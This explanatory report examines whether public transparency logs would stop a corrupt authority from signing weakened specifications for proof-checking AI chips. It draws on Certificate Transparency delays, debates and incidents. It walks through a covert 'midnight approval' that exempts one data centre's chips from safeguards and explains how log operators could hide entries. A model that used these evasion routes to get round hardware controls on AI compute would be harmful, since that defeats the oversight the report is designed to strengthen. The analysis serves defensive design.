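# Do public logs of AI safety approvals deter misuse or prevent it? Detection delay and waiting periods

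## What does a public log of approvals do when a signer misuses its key?

Some researchers want to build safeguards for artificial intelligence into the chips that run it. Under their plan, the chips in a data centre would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that it stays within the limits stated in a formal document, the *specification*. A *signing authority* would approve specifications by signing them digitally with a secret cryptographic key, and the chips would check the signature before enforcing the specification. If the authority signed a bad specification, because someone bribed its staff or its government ordered it to, the chips would enforce it in the same way.

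One remedy, borrowed from website security, is to require the authority to enter each approval in a *transparency log*, a public record that anyone can read and nobody can alter without leaving evidence. Anyone could then see a harmful approval, but only after the authority had signed it, and perhaps after a data centre had used it. Whether such a log stops misuse, discourages it or only documents it therefore depends partly on timing. No log for AI approvals has a known track record, and the chips do not yet exist. Most of the evidence has to come from fields that already keep such logs or impose waiting periods: website certificates, software packages, and smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that move money by fixed rules.

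### Provable contracts

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes an ambitious version of the plan. It builds on *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis, for fairly modest properties of programs. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that machine learning can now find proofs too complex for people to write, which would let the method cover much more. They pair the code with *provably compliant hardware*. For example, a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models, would be able to run only code with a valid proof. More generally, a *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. They have drones and DNA synthesis machines in mind as well as GPUs.

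The scheme depends on proofs being quick to check but hard to find, since the search space grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath proof system that takes 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. It therefore doesn't matter to the scheme who wrote the program. A hostile AI could write both the program and the proof and would gain nothing, because a false theorem has no valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro say that compliance comes "not by fear of sanctions from a court" but from the system's physical inability to break the contract, and they compare the hardware's limits to laws of physics.

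Once a signing authority enters the picture, the chip's decision comes down to two tests. Write *P* for the program, *S* for the specification, *π* for the proof and *σ* for the signature. The chip runs *P* only if

- *σ* is a valid signature by the authority on *S*, and
- *π* is a valid proof that *P* satisfies *S*.

The proof test carries all the mathematical assurance. The signature test establishes only that whoever held the key signed *S*.

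### Where fear of sanctions comes back in

Tegmark and Omohundro divide making proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. They would have AI do most of this but want humans to stay in control of the specification, with AI helping to ensure that it omits nothing desirable. They argue that people don't need to follow the proofs as long as they understand the specifications and the checker.

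Safety under that arrangement depends heavily on the specification. Suppose the authority replaces *S* with a weaker version, *S′*. Every program that satisfies *S* also satisfies *S′*, and so do some others. If one of those others is dangerous, its owner can supply a valid proof that it satisfies *S′*, and the chip will run it. This requires no false proof or tampering with the chip, because the contract that the hardware cannot violate now permits the harm.

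The theoretical argument for the scheme does not help when a signer misuses its key. Tegmark and Omohundro reason from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in all models has a proof. They conclude that a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a capable adversary may find. That is a reason to insist on proof of whatever property people demand, but it leaves open which property they should demand and who decides.

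They write that people are open to persuasion, bribery and blackmail, and that small groups with too much power become targets. Part of their answer is the *provable meta-contract*, hardware that constrains how anyone creates or changes other contracts, for example by fixing a voting procedure. A vote means a briber has to reach more people, but the voters still decide the result. A stricter meta-contract might rule out harmful changes altogether, but someone would have to define "harmful" formally and in advance. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the AI chip design most similar to proof-checking hardware. They think that binding future rules in this way is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions, and that the people with the power to set the rules might not choose to limit that power.

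The hardware constrains every participant except the signer. Only conscience, colleagues, and the fear of punishment hold a signer back, and Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to avoid relying on that fear.

### Detection, deterrence and prevention

*Detecting* misuse means finding out that it has happened. A woman who sees a stranger's purchase on her bank statement has detected fraud, but the money has already left her account.

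To *deter* misuse is to make its expected consequences bad enough that someone who would otherwise commit it decides not to. For example, trams in many cities have no ticket barriers, but passengers who would rather not pay still buy tickets because an inspector may board and fine them.

*Preventing* misuse means making it impossible or ineffective, whatever the person wants. For example, a microwave oven does not heat while its door is open, even if the cook wants it to.

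Detection can deter misuse only if the would-be offender expects to be detected and to face unpleasant consequences. It can also prevent misuse, but only if it comes before the act takes effect and someone has the power to step in. For example, a bank statement would prevent fraud if the bank held every payment until the customer had checked the statement.

Petrie and colleagues make a similar distinction for chips. Under one arrangement, the hardware only verifies what people have done with it, so nothing directly stops a violation and cooperation depends on transparency and accountability. Under the other, the hardware enforces the rules itself. They recommend this for cases where deterrence fails, such as terrorist organisations that are indifferent to punishment or states strong enough to resist it. A regime of proof-checking chips with a public log would combine the two awkwardly, because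 the chips would enforce the rules on everyone who uses them, while the authority that writes those rules would be subject only to transparency.

### How a transparency log works

The model for such logs is *Certificate Transparency* (CT), the system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular site, and browsers rely on it to tell the real site from an impostor. Organisations that browsers trust, called *certificate authorities*, sign the certificates. In 2011 a hacker broke into one of them, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates, which prompted the creation of CT. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the goal of the system as "not to directly prevent misissuance, but to be able to detect any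 misissuance" after the event. Misissuance means signing a certificate for someone with no right to it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs CT logs itself, so it describes the system as an insider and a supporter.

Applied to AI approvals, the process would run as follows.

1. The authority signs a specification, as a certificate authority signs a certificate.
2. It submits the signed specification to a log, or to several logs that different organisations run. The log server returns a signed timestamp, which amounts to a promise to publish the entry soon (for certificates, normally within 24 hours).
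3. The log server includes the entry in the public record.
4. Monitors read the new entries. A *monitor* is a person or a program that looks for entries that should not be there.
5. If a monitor finds one, people respond. In the case of certificates, somebody raises the alarm, the certificate authority revokes the certificate, and makers of browsers and operating systems can block it.

Cryptography secures the record at the third step. The log server computes a *hash* of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one value, the *root*, remains. Any change to an old entry would change the root. The operator signs and publishes the root at intervals, so anyone who has kept an old root can check that the present log still contains everything the earlier one did. Proving that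 an entry is in the log requires only the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the root, about log₂ *n* of them for a log of *n* entries. For a million entries that is 20 hashes, few enough for a chip to check.

The last two steps have no such mathematical guarantee. Somebody has to read the entry, understand it, and have the authority and the will to act. A website's owner knows which certificates she ordered, so an extra one stands out. A specification for AI workloads has no owner in that sense, so a monitor would have to judge whether a change in a formal text is harmful. Petrie and colleagues give an example of how hard that can be: a chip searching for flaws in a computer system cannot detect whether its user means to repair or exploit them. Someone reading a specification that permits such searches could not tell either. Because the log only grows, a response cannot remove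 the entry, and chips would have to receive notice of a withdrawal by some other route.

### An approval signed at midnight

At 00:00 on a Monday, a signing authority signs a weakened specification that lets one data centre run a dangerous workload. The current specification requires every large AI program to carry a proof that certain safeguards stay switched on, including a filter against the design of pathogens. The new one keeps this requirement but exempts chips in a range of serial numbers that covers that data centre. The data centre's operator has a program that the current specification blocks, and already holds a proof that the program satisfies the new one. The signer hopes that nobody will notice in time, which makes this a *covert approval*.

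The authority submits the specification to the log, receives the timestamp and passes both to the operator. The chips check the signature, the proof and the evidence of logging, and all three are valid. If the log is the only safeguard, the program can then start, perhaps within minutes. Monitors may not read the entry until Monday morning, or until a month later.

The example rests on two assumptions that favor the log. The first is that the log shows everyone the same entries. A dishonest operator could otherwise show the chips a record that contains the approval and show monitors a record that does not, which cryptographers call a *split view*. The second is that chips accept only logged approvals. Without that rule, the signer would skip the submission. Cloudflare's experience shows why this rule matters. Many browsers reject a certificate without proof of logging in at least two logs,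 but most programs that look up internet addresses do not require this. Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued certificates for one of Cloudflare's address-lookup services without permission, and they were discovered because Fina happened to log them. Cloudflare called the detection lucky.

Under both assumptions, the log prevents the signer from getting the chips to act on an approval that never enters the public record. The log also creates evidence, because the entry carries the authority's signature. The authority cannot deny that its key produced the entry, though its officials can still claim that a thief had the key. However, the signer can still act before anyone has read the entry.

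### The state of the hardware in late 2026

Nobody has publicly shown a working chip of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms, as of April 2026, on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates flexHEG, the design by Petrie and colleagues, as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. It rates cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties at once, which would divide the signer's power among them, as "speculative". Ansari found no prototype of such a system and no settled answer to basic questions such as who the signatories should be or what happens when one of them does not reply.

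Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and enforcement, and that it would take another four years until enough chips carry the mechanism. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore reach wide coverage between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

FlexHEG would put a *guarantee processor* between the AI chip and the outside world and seal both in an enclosure that wipes their secrets if anyone tampers with it. A group of states would have to sign any update to its rules. The companion volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), proposes publishing the processor's design so that inspectors can compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. Petrie and colleagues, who wrote for the British research agency ARIA, are confident that some variant is feasible. But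 they write that the full vision, in which the device itself checks every rule automatically, appears unlikely to be feasible, because malicious intent is not a technical property that a chip can observe and because nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough. Their assessment counts heavily against proof-checking hardware in the form that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, since they want something close to it themselves.

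Modest funding might settle some of these doubts. An undated essay from the Washington think tank IFP proposes a three-year research programme of about $30 million to produce a prototype that works in a realistic setting, and would leave the rest to industry.

The signature part of the scheme is more developed than the proof part. Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centres, already has keys fused into it at manufacture and verifies the signature on its own firmware when it starts, as Ansari notes. Nvidia has since added monitoring. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025) reported in December that the company had introduced location-tracking software and insisted that it contained no "kill switch". By May 2026 Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service was generally available, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026)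 lists its functions as operational visibility, health monitoring and integrity validation.

Late in 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, though it was not yet law. The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. It concerns where a chip is, and requiring checks of proofs about what the chip runs would be a much larger step.

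*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that full flexHEG mechanisms would mainly come in new chips, while older chips would keep working for years with few or no guarantees. Even if the design succeeded, a data centre full of older chips could run the dangerous program without any authority's signature.

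## How long after signing can an approval stay out of public view?

In the midnight example, the chips accepted a timestamp from the log server as evidence of logging. That timestamp is only the log operator's promise to publish the entry. If the operator takes a day to publish it, the data centre can run the dangerous program all Monday while no monitor can read the approval that allowed it.

Certificate Transparency has had this gap between signing and publication from the start. Its designers accepted it so that websites could still get certificates quickly, and engineers are only now replacing the arrangement.

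### Why the log server answers before it publishes

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out the original rules. A log server must answer a valid submission immediately with a *signed certificate timestamp* (SCT), which commits the operator to adding the certificate to the log within a fixed period. This period, the *maximum merge delay* (MMD), is conventionally 24 hours.

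1. A website asks a certificate authority for a certificate.
2. The authority prepares a *precertificate*, a copy of the planned certificate with a marker that makes browsers reject it, and sends it to several log servers.
3. Each log server returns an SCT at once.
4. The authority puts the SCTs into the real certificate, signs it and hands it over. Browsers now accept it.
5. Some time before the MMD runs out, each log server adds the precertificate to its tree and publishes a new signed root. Monitors can now find the entry.

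Between steps 4 and 5, the certificate works but no monitor can see it. If the authority issued it to an impostor, the impostor can use it during that time without the real site's owner finding it in a log.

Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains why the designers did not require certificates to be published before they were issued. If a log published one new root a day, a website would wait 12 hours for its certificate on average and 24 hours at worst, whereas certificate authorities normally issue one within seconds. A new site could perhaps tolerate the wait, but it would be an emergency for a busy site whose certificate had just expired. Certificate authorities also had little reason to cooperate, because logging does not protect their customers from a bad certificate issued by another authority. Google, which was pushing for the system, therefore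 had to make logging easy for them.

The 24-hour limit holds only if operators are honest. A certificate authority and a log operator who work together can produce an SCT for a certificate and never add it to the log. Browsers would accept the certificate, and the site's owner would never find it in the log. Chrome makes this harder by requiring SCTs from two logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. It also checks a small sample of the SCTs its users encounter against Google's own records, but only after the browser has accepted the certificate. Educated Guesswork notes that this check is likely to catch a certificate only if the attacker uses it fairly often. A similar check would probably miss an approval that one data centre uses once.

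### The argument over "Strict CT"

In January 2017, Richard Barnes of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, raised the problem with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet technical standards. In *WGLC comments on draft-ietf-trans-6962-bis-24*, Barnes (2017) argued that nobody can build a publicly verifiable log that relies on SCTs. Browsers could refuse any certificate without proof that it was already in the log, but that would slow down issuance. They could instead accept an SCT provisionally and look for the entry a few minutes later, but Barnes saw no good way to do that, because asking a log about a certificate reveals which website the user is visiting. Exempting only very new certificates would not help either, because a dishonest authority can put a recent date on any certificate.

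Barnes also estimated the delays and downloads that publishing first would require. In December 2016, one of Google's logs, Pilot, took about eight minutes to receive 2,048 certificates. If it had published a root after each batch of that size, websites would have waited minutes for a certificate, but every browser would have had to download about 6,000 roots a month and the proofs connecting them, roughly 4 megabytes in total. He sketched a simpler data structure that would have cut this to about 192 kilobytes.

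That May, Eran Messeri of Google circulated a proposal called "Strict CT", under which browsers would demand proof of inclusion. Hoffman-Andrews (2017), who worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *Write-up of the "Strict CT" variant*. He expected getting a certificate to become as routine a part of setting up a site as finding a host. He asked whether the web would accept a 24-hour delay for every new site, and called that "a big step backwards".

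Messeri had listed ways to soften the rule. One was to let individual websites opt in. Hoffman-Andrews considered this the most plausible version but doubted that protecting a few sites was worth the complexity. Another was for browsers to accept a certificate with only an SCT for a limited time, then demand proof. Hoffman-Andrews objected that a log server may sign any number of new SCTs for the same certificate and need not disclose them, so an attacker could keep restarting the grace period. Only the log's operator could notice, and the rule was meant to guard against the operator. Browsers went on accepting SCTs.

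The two objections that most damaged Strict CT, the urgency of getting new websites online and the privacy of people browsing them, have little to do with AI chips.

### What has to happen within the 24 hours

A year later the same community found that its members disagreed about what the MMD required. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, ran a log called Yeti that had published its signed roots on time, and the roots covered every entry. But people could not download the entries themselves, and some monitors reported that this lasted more than 24 hours. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert attributed part of the trouble to a surge in requests for the log's contents, from about 10 an hour to 600,000.

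The dispute was about the difference between publishing a fingerprint and publishing the content. The signed root is a fingerprint, or hash, of the whole log. It exposes any later tampering, but nobody can read a certificate or a specification from it.

Joyce (2018), in *Maximum Merge Delay*, showed that a loose reading of the rule would let an entry stay out of public view for almost 48 hours. Suppose a log server returns an SCT at 00:00 on Monday. At 23:59 it signs a root that covers the new entry, but it does not publish the root until 23:58 on Tuesday, when the root is still less than 24 hours old. The operator has added the entry within the MMD and has never published an out-of-date root. Joyce, who worked on Google's monitoring of the logs, wanted the limit to cover publication of the root as well as its signing. Ryan Hurst, another participant, preferred to measure a log's internal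 state and its availability separately, but he agreed that a gap of nearly two days was unacceptable.

Alex Cohn described how a malicious log operator could hide an entry. The operator could add the entry, publish the root and even supply proofs of inclusion, but return an error whenever anyone asked for the entry itself. It could also answer the browser makers' compliance checks correctly while returning errors to everyone else. Joyce replied that Google's tools download every entry, so a log could not hide one from Google. She added that the tools had not yet been reading Yeti, because Google started using them on a log only after Chrome had accepted it.

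Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, suggested counting both late publication and unreadable entries as downtime against the 99% availability that Chrome requires. Monitors see the entry late in both cases. But 1% of three months is about 22 hours, so under his rule an operator could withhold an entry for most of a day without penalty.

### The limit compared with practice

Most certificate logs have been much faster than the limit. Korzhitskii, Nemec and Carlsson (2022), in *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency*, measured 45 logs over one week in June 2021. They took random certificates from existing logs, submitted them to other logs about 108,000 times, and recorded how long it took for a published root to cover each one. The shortest delay was 1.0 second, the median 6.4 minutes and the longest 13.0 hours.

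Logs run by TrustAsia and by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, published new submissions within seconds, and Google's did so within about a minute. DigiCert's logs took almost 13 hours, even though they signed a new root every hour, so a new root did not necessarily include the newest submissions.

The measurement covers a normal week in which no operator had anything to hide. Someone who wanted to keep an approval hidden for longer would pick the slowest log the rules allowed, so in that case the 13-hour delay matters more than the median.

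Operators have also exceeded the MMD. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) refers to several incidents in which important logs did so, and Ayer had mentioned one, at a log called Aviator, in the 2018 discussion. Browser makers can respond by no longer trusting the log, but this is awkward because it hurts the certificate authorities that depend on the log and leaves fewer logs for everyone else.

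Josh Aas, writing for Let's Encrypt, attributes the weaknesses of the old design largely to growth. His organisation now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Each of its log databases covered only half a year but held 7 to 10 terabytes, and clients trying to read a whole log sometimes overloaded the database. Operators who limited the rate of requests to prevent this also slowed down the monitors. Let's Encrypt announced that it would shut down its old-style logs at the end of February 2026, so the 2021 figures increasingly describe a system that is being retired.

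### Publishing before answering

The replacement reverses steps 3 and 5. Valsorda (2024), in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, introduced a design developed with Let's Encrypt, in which the log server adds a batch of submissions to the tree every second and returns the SCTs only afterward. The certificate authority waits about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most. The wait that Hoffman-Andrews feared in 2017 depended on how often logs would publish, and it nearly disappeared once a log could publish every second.

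Sunlight runs on a single server, which makes it cheap and simple but more prone to short outages. When a log is down, certificate authorities have to use another one. Filippo Valsorda, who designed Sunlight, considers this a reasonable tradeoff as long as there are enough logs.

In *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2024) proposed that Chrome limit the MMD for logs of this type to 10 seconds. Adit Sachde, a reader of the proposal, objected that logs would have to publish entries twice. These logs serve their entries in files of 256, and a log that receives 15 certificates a second collects only 150 in ten seconds. It would have to publish partly filled files and then publish the same entries again in full ones, which he estimated would double the number of requests and raise bandwidth by half. Since monitors checked for new entries at most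 once a minute, he suggested 60 seconds.

*Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) announced the final rule, which set the limit at one minute or less. Luke Valenta of Cloudflare asked why the limit was not zero, since the new SCTs state the entry's position in the log. The answer was that a server can assign a position before it publishes the entry, and that copies take time to spread even after publication.

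Browsers gain less from this than might be expected from the figures. An SCT from a Sunlight log is still a signature that the browser takes on trust, and a dishonest operator can run different software and sign SCTs for entries that it never adds. The SCT includes the entry's position in the log, which makes it easier to ask for a proof of inclusion later, but the browser still accepts the certificate without one.

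### Certificates that carry their own proof

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that would remove the promise altogether. The certificate authority first adds an entry to its own log and signs the log's new state. It then submits that state to *cosigners*, independent organisations that check that the log has only grown and add their signatures. Some cosigners also act as *mirrors*, keeping a full public copy of the log. The authority can assemble the certificate only once it has the cosigners' signatures. The certificate contains the entry, a proof that the log includes it, and the signatures.

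Browser makers are moving towards publishing first largely to save bandwidth. Signatures that can withstand a quantum computer are much larger than current ones, 2,420 bytes instead of 64 for one common choice, and a certificate with two SCTs needs several of them.

The proof in one of Chrome's new quantum-resistant certificates shows that the entry is in a tree the authority has signed, but the public can read that tree only if someone publishes it. Ahmed therefore slightly overstates the protection in *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome* by writing that nobody could physically issue such a certificate without its appearing in a public log. Mirrors solve this problem if browsers require them, since the design makes mirroring optional for a cosigner. In its test programme, Chrome requires a mirror's signature on certificates that carry their own signatures.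 Apple has chosen three cosignatures and a validity of seven days, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*.

Merkle Tree Certificates were still at the trial stage in late 2026. The IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures* page listed version 08 of the specification, dated 1 November, as a working-group draft. Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* describes a trial by Cloudflare and Chrome with 1,000 websites and half of the installations of a test version of Chrome, in which a conventional certificate backed up every new one. Let's Encrypt was aiming for a test environment by the end of 2026 and a production-ready one in 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale* (2026). Cloudflare announced its own certificate authority for these certificates in *Building a post-quantum certificate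 authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026). It plans to start issuing them in early 2027 and has applied to four of the programmes through which browser and system makers decide which certificate authorities to trust, according to Zorz's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026).

### What an approval log could do

A log of AI approvals could avoid relying on promises to log an approval later. A signing authority might approve a few specifications a month, after weeks of review, so a delay of a minute or even an hour before the chips accept one would rarely matter. The privacy problem that stopped browsers from checking logs would not arise either, because the data centre's operator could deliver the proof of inclusion with the specification and the chip would not have to send a query.

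The chips would then accept a specification only with the authority's signature, a proof that the specification is in the log, and signatures from several mirrors confirming that they have published the full entry. The signer could use a bad approval in secret only with the help of every mirror that signed, because any honest one would have published the entry.

The mirrors would have to require the full content of each entry. An authority might prefer to log only a hash, arguing that attackers could learn from the text of a safety specification what the safeguards look for. The log would then prove when the authority committed to the text, but monitors couldn't judge the text until it was published.

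A less obvious way to hide content is to move it into a separate file. In the midnight example, the weakened specification exempts a range of chip serial numbers. The signer could replace that range with the hash of a file that contains it. The log entry would look complete but would not include the exempted serial numbers. Mirrors should therefore refuse to sign until they hold every file the specification depends on. A chip can count the mirrors' signatures, but it cannot check whether a reader could understand what they published.

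Even with all of this in place, publication would give monitors no head start unless the chips also enforced a waiting period.

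## How long does it take people to notice a bad approval and undo it?

Publication does not stop a bad approval from working. The *exposure window* is the whole time from the authority's signature to the moment the chips stop accepting the approval. As a sum:

*W* = publish + notice + judge + revoke + apply

- *Publish* is the time until anyone can read the entry.
- *Notice* is the time until someone picks it out as suspicious.
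- *Judge* is the time until the people responsible conclude that it is bad.
- *Revoke* is the time until someone with the power to withdraw it does so.
- *Apply* is the time until the chips act on the withdrawal.

The *detection latency* is the time from signing until someone recognises the approval as bad, and it consists of publishing, noticing and judging. The steps can overlap. For example, a browser maker may block a suspicious certificate before anyone knows how it was issued, which makes the window shorter than the sum of the steps.

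Korzhitskii and colleagues similarly describe the time to revoke a website certificate as the time to deliver a request to the certificate authority, plus the time to process it, plus the time to publish the certificate's new status. They proposed that owners instead file the request in a CT log as a *postcertificate*, a copy of the certificate with a marker asking for its revocation. The total would then be the time the log takes to publish the request, plus the time the authority takes to find it, plus the time to publish the new status.

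Both versions start when somebody wants the certificate revoked and end when the authority publishes the new status, whether or not any browser has read it. The exposure window also includes the time spent noticing and judging the problem beforehand and applying the new status afterward. In two of the three cases that follow, noticing took longer than all the other steps combined.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

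Between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the numerical address of a Cloudflare service. The certificates looked odd because they named a fictitious organisation, TEST D.D., and most of the domain names on them did not exist. The first public report that Cloudflare lists is a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first certificate.

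That figure overstates the exposure, because Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve certificates. It revoked the first after 33 minutes, four others within five minutes of issuing them, and the remaining four after 19 to 42 days. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, which may explain the quick revocations. At least one unauthorised certificate was valid for about 144 days.

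Three were still valid when the Hacker News post appeared, and the oldest had been in the logs for 99 days. The timeline below, in UTC, shows how long the later steps can take even when the evidence is public and the answer is obvious.

1. On 2 September at 04:50, someone reported the certificates through Cloudflare's programme for outside security reports. Cloudflare's staff misclassified the report.
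2. On 3 September at 02:35, a second report arrived by the same route, and they misclassified that too.
3. At 10:59, the team picked up a report on a public mailing list about CT.
4. At 12:08, Cloudflare declared an incident. Within 16 minutes it had notified Fina, Microsoft and an EU body that also listed Fina as trusted, and asked Fina to revoke the certificates. Its initial list contained nine of the twelve.
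5. At 21:27, Microsoft, whose products trusted Fina by default, said that it was blocking the certificates.
6. On 4 September, between 06:13 and 06:34, Fina revoked the last three.

The right people at Cloudflare read a report more than two days after the Hacker News post. They then took about an hour to judge it, since Cloudflare knew that it had not asked for the certificates. Fina revoked the certificates between 19 and 20 hours after the team picked up the report.

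Cloudflare should have been an unusually good monitor, because it sells a service that warns customers about certificates issued for their sites. It gives three reasons for missing the bad certificates. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Even if it had, Cloudflare had not built good enough filters to pick out the suspicious certificates among its many legitimate ones, and its staff could not keep up by hand. Because the alerts were noisy, it had also left them off for some of its domains.

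Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate it. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys needed to use the certificates, but Cloudflare could not verify this. The case shows how long a harmful log entry can go unread, but it is weaker evidence of how a determined attacker would behave.

### The interception of jabber.ru

An attacker did use the certificates in the second case. Jabber.ru is a Russian chat service that has run since 2000. In 2023, someone placed a machine between its users and its servers in Germany, decrypted the messages and passed them on. To do this without setting off warnings in users' chat programs, the attacker needed valid certificates for the service, and obtained six from Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority. Such an authority checks that an applicant controls a site by sending a request to it, and someone who controls the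 site's network traffic can answer that request.

*Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023) dates the first of these certificates to 18 April. ValdikSS, whom The Record describes as a pseudonymous anti-censorship researcher, investigated with the service's administrator. They could confirm the interception only from 21 July but thought it might have begun in April.

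The attack came to light on 16 October, when the administrator tried to connect and got a message that the certificate had expired. All the certificates on the server were up to date. The expired one belonged to the attacker, who had renewed one certificate three days earlier but failed to renew another. The investigators searched crt.sh, a public database of logged certificates, only after this, and found all six. The earliest had been there for 181 days.

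Each real certificate covered one of the service's two domains and all its subdomains, but some of the fraudulent ones left out the subdomains or covered both domains together. ValdikSS lists log monitoring among the measures that could have revealed the attack "from day 1", and names a service that would have emailed the administrator about each new certificate.

*Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, whose author also wrote a technical standard that lets a site restrict who can obtain certificates for it, suggests that a volunteer service might not have signed up for monitoring because the main commercial monitor was probably too expensive. The article also calls for tools that warn owners only about certificates they did not request, which would address the filtering problem Cloudflare had.

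The article points out that the attacker was careless. Most chat programs, unlike browsers, accept unlogged certificates, so a more careful attacker could have looked for an authority willing to issue one without logging it. Chips that refuse unlogged approvals would block that method, but they would not help if nobody looked at a logged approval for six months.

ValdikSS suspects that the hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode, set up the interception at the request of the German police, but nobody had confirmed this when the report appeared. The interception stopped soon after the investigators began testing the network on 18 October and contacted both companies. ValdikSS does not mention revocation playing any part in stopping it.

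### A test certificate for google.com

In 2015, Google took at most about four days to detect a precertificate for google.com that it had not requested. Thawte, a brand of the certificate authority Symantec, issued the precertificate at about 19:20 GMT on 14 September. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced on 18 September that Google had discovered it through the logs. The announcement does not give the exact time of discovery, which must have been earlier because Google had already discussed the matter with Symantec.

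This case was easy to detect because Google had created the logging system and knew which certificates it had ordered. Since January, Chrome had also required authorities to log Extended Validation certificates like this one, for which they check the applicant's legal identity more thoroughly. Google blocked the certificate's key in Chrome, but the precertificate was valid for only one day and had expired before the announcement, so its expiry probably ended the exposure before any person did.

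The delay was much longer for Symantec's other test certificates. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, the company had been issuing certificates for domains it did not control since April 2009, more than six years earlier. Authorities generally did not log ordinary certificates at the time. Sleevi (2015) wrote in Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that logging them might have exposed the problem sooner.

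Symantec also struggled to establish how many improper certificates it had issued. Its *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) describes a review of more than 100,000 test certificates dating back to 1995, which brought the total to 23. Google then found several more with "only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work", as Sleevi put it. Symantec reopened its investigation and found another 164, plus about 2,500 for unregistered domains. According to Mozilla, Symantec did not finish identifying and revoking the certificates for registered domains until March 2016.

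A public log therefore helped outsiders check the company's account of its own mistakes. But the extra certificates that Google found in a few minutes were already in the logs, and it seems nobody had reported them until Google looked. If a signing authority were caught approving one harmful specification, monitors would also need to reread its earlier approvals.

### How much monitors miss

Website owners can read the logs themselves, but few have the resources. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, calculated that in 2018 an owner would have had to process about 5 million records a day, or 28 gigabytes, to cover even the smallest adequate set of logs. By 2020 this had passed 7 million records a day. Most owners therefore depend on companies that read the logs for them.

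Li and colleagues tested five such services in October 2018 by searching for the certificates of 6,000 websites. No service returned the complete set for every site, and for some sites even the combined results were probably incomplete. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites these and related experiments and reports that 12.6% to 52.3% of the relevant certificates were missing from the results.

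Those percentages cover all certificates, and nearly all the missing ones were presumably legitimate, but an attacker could exploit the gaps. Sun and colleagues found that one search service was case-sensitive, so a search for "www.facebook.com" would not return a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", though browsers treat the two as the same name. In a 52-day trial in early 2020, their software compared the results of six services and found 14 design or implementation flaws. The data is old and the operators may have fixed these flaws, but Sun and colleagues also point out that nothing in CT's design checks the monitors.

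*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) proposes receipts that would make it possible to show that a monitor was at fault if it saw a fraudulent certificate and did not alert the owner who hired it. Owners could also use the receipts to test a monitor from time to time, or to check several monitors against each other.

Speed is less of a problem, because programs can read log entries almost at once. Korzhitskii and colleagues compared when logs published their test certificates in 2021 with when Censys, a large monitoring service, recorded them. For most logs, Censys recorded a certificate soon after publication. For some of Google's logs, it did so before the researchers' own probes could detect the publication. Censys took longer with two of Cloudflare's logs, but still recorded their entries well within 24 hours. The long delays in the Fina and jabber.ru cases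 arose because nobody had arranged for a suitable alert to reach a person who would act on it.

### Noticing an approval is easier than judging it

A log of AI approvals would be much easier to read than a log of website certificates. If the authority signs a few specifications a month, a monitor can download all of them and have a person read each one. Alerts would not get lost among thousands of routine renewals, as a site owner's can, and the signer would gain little from tricks with capital letters.

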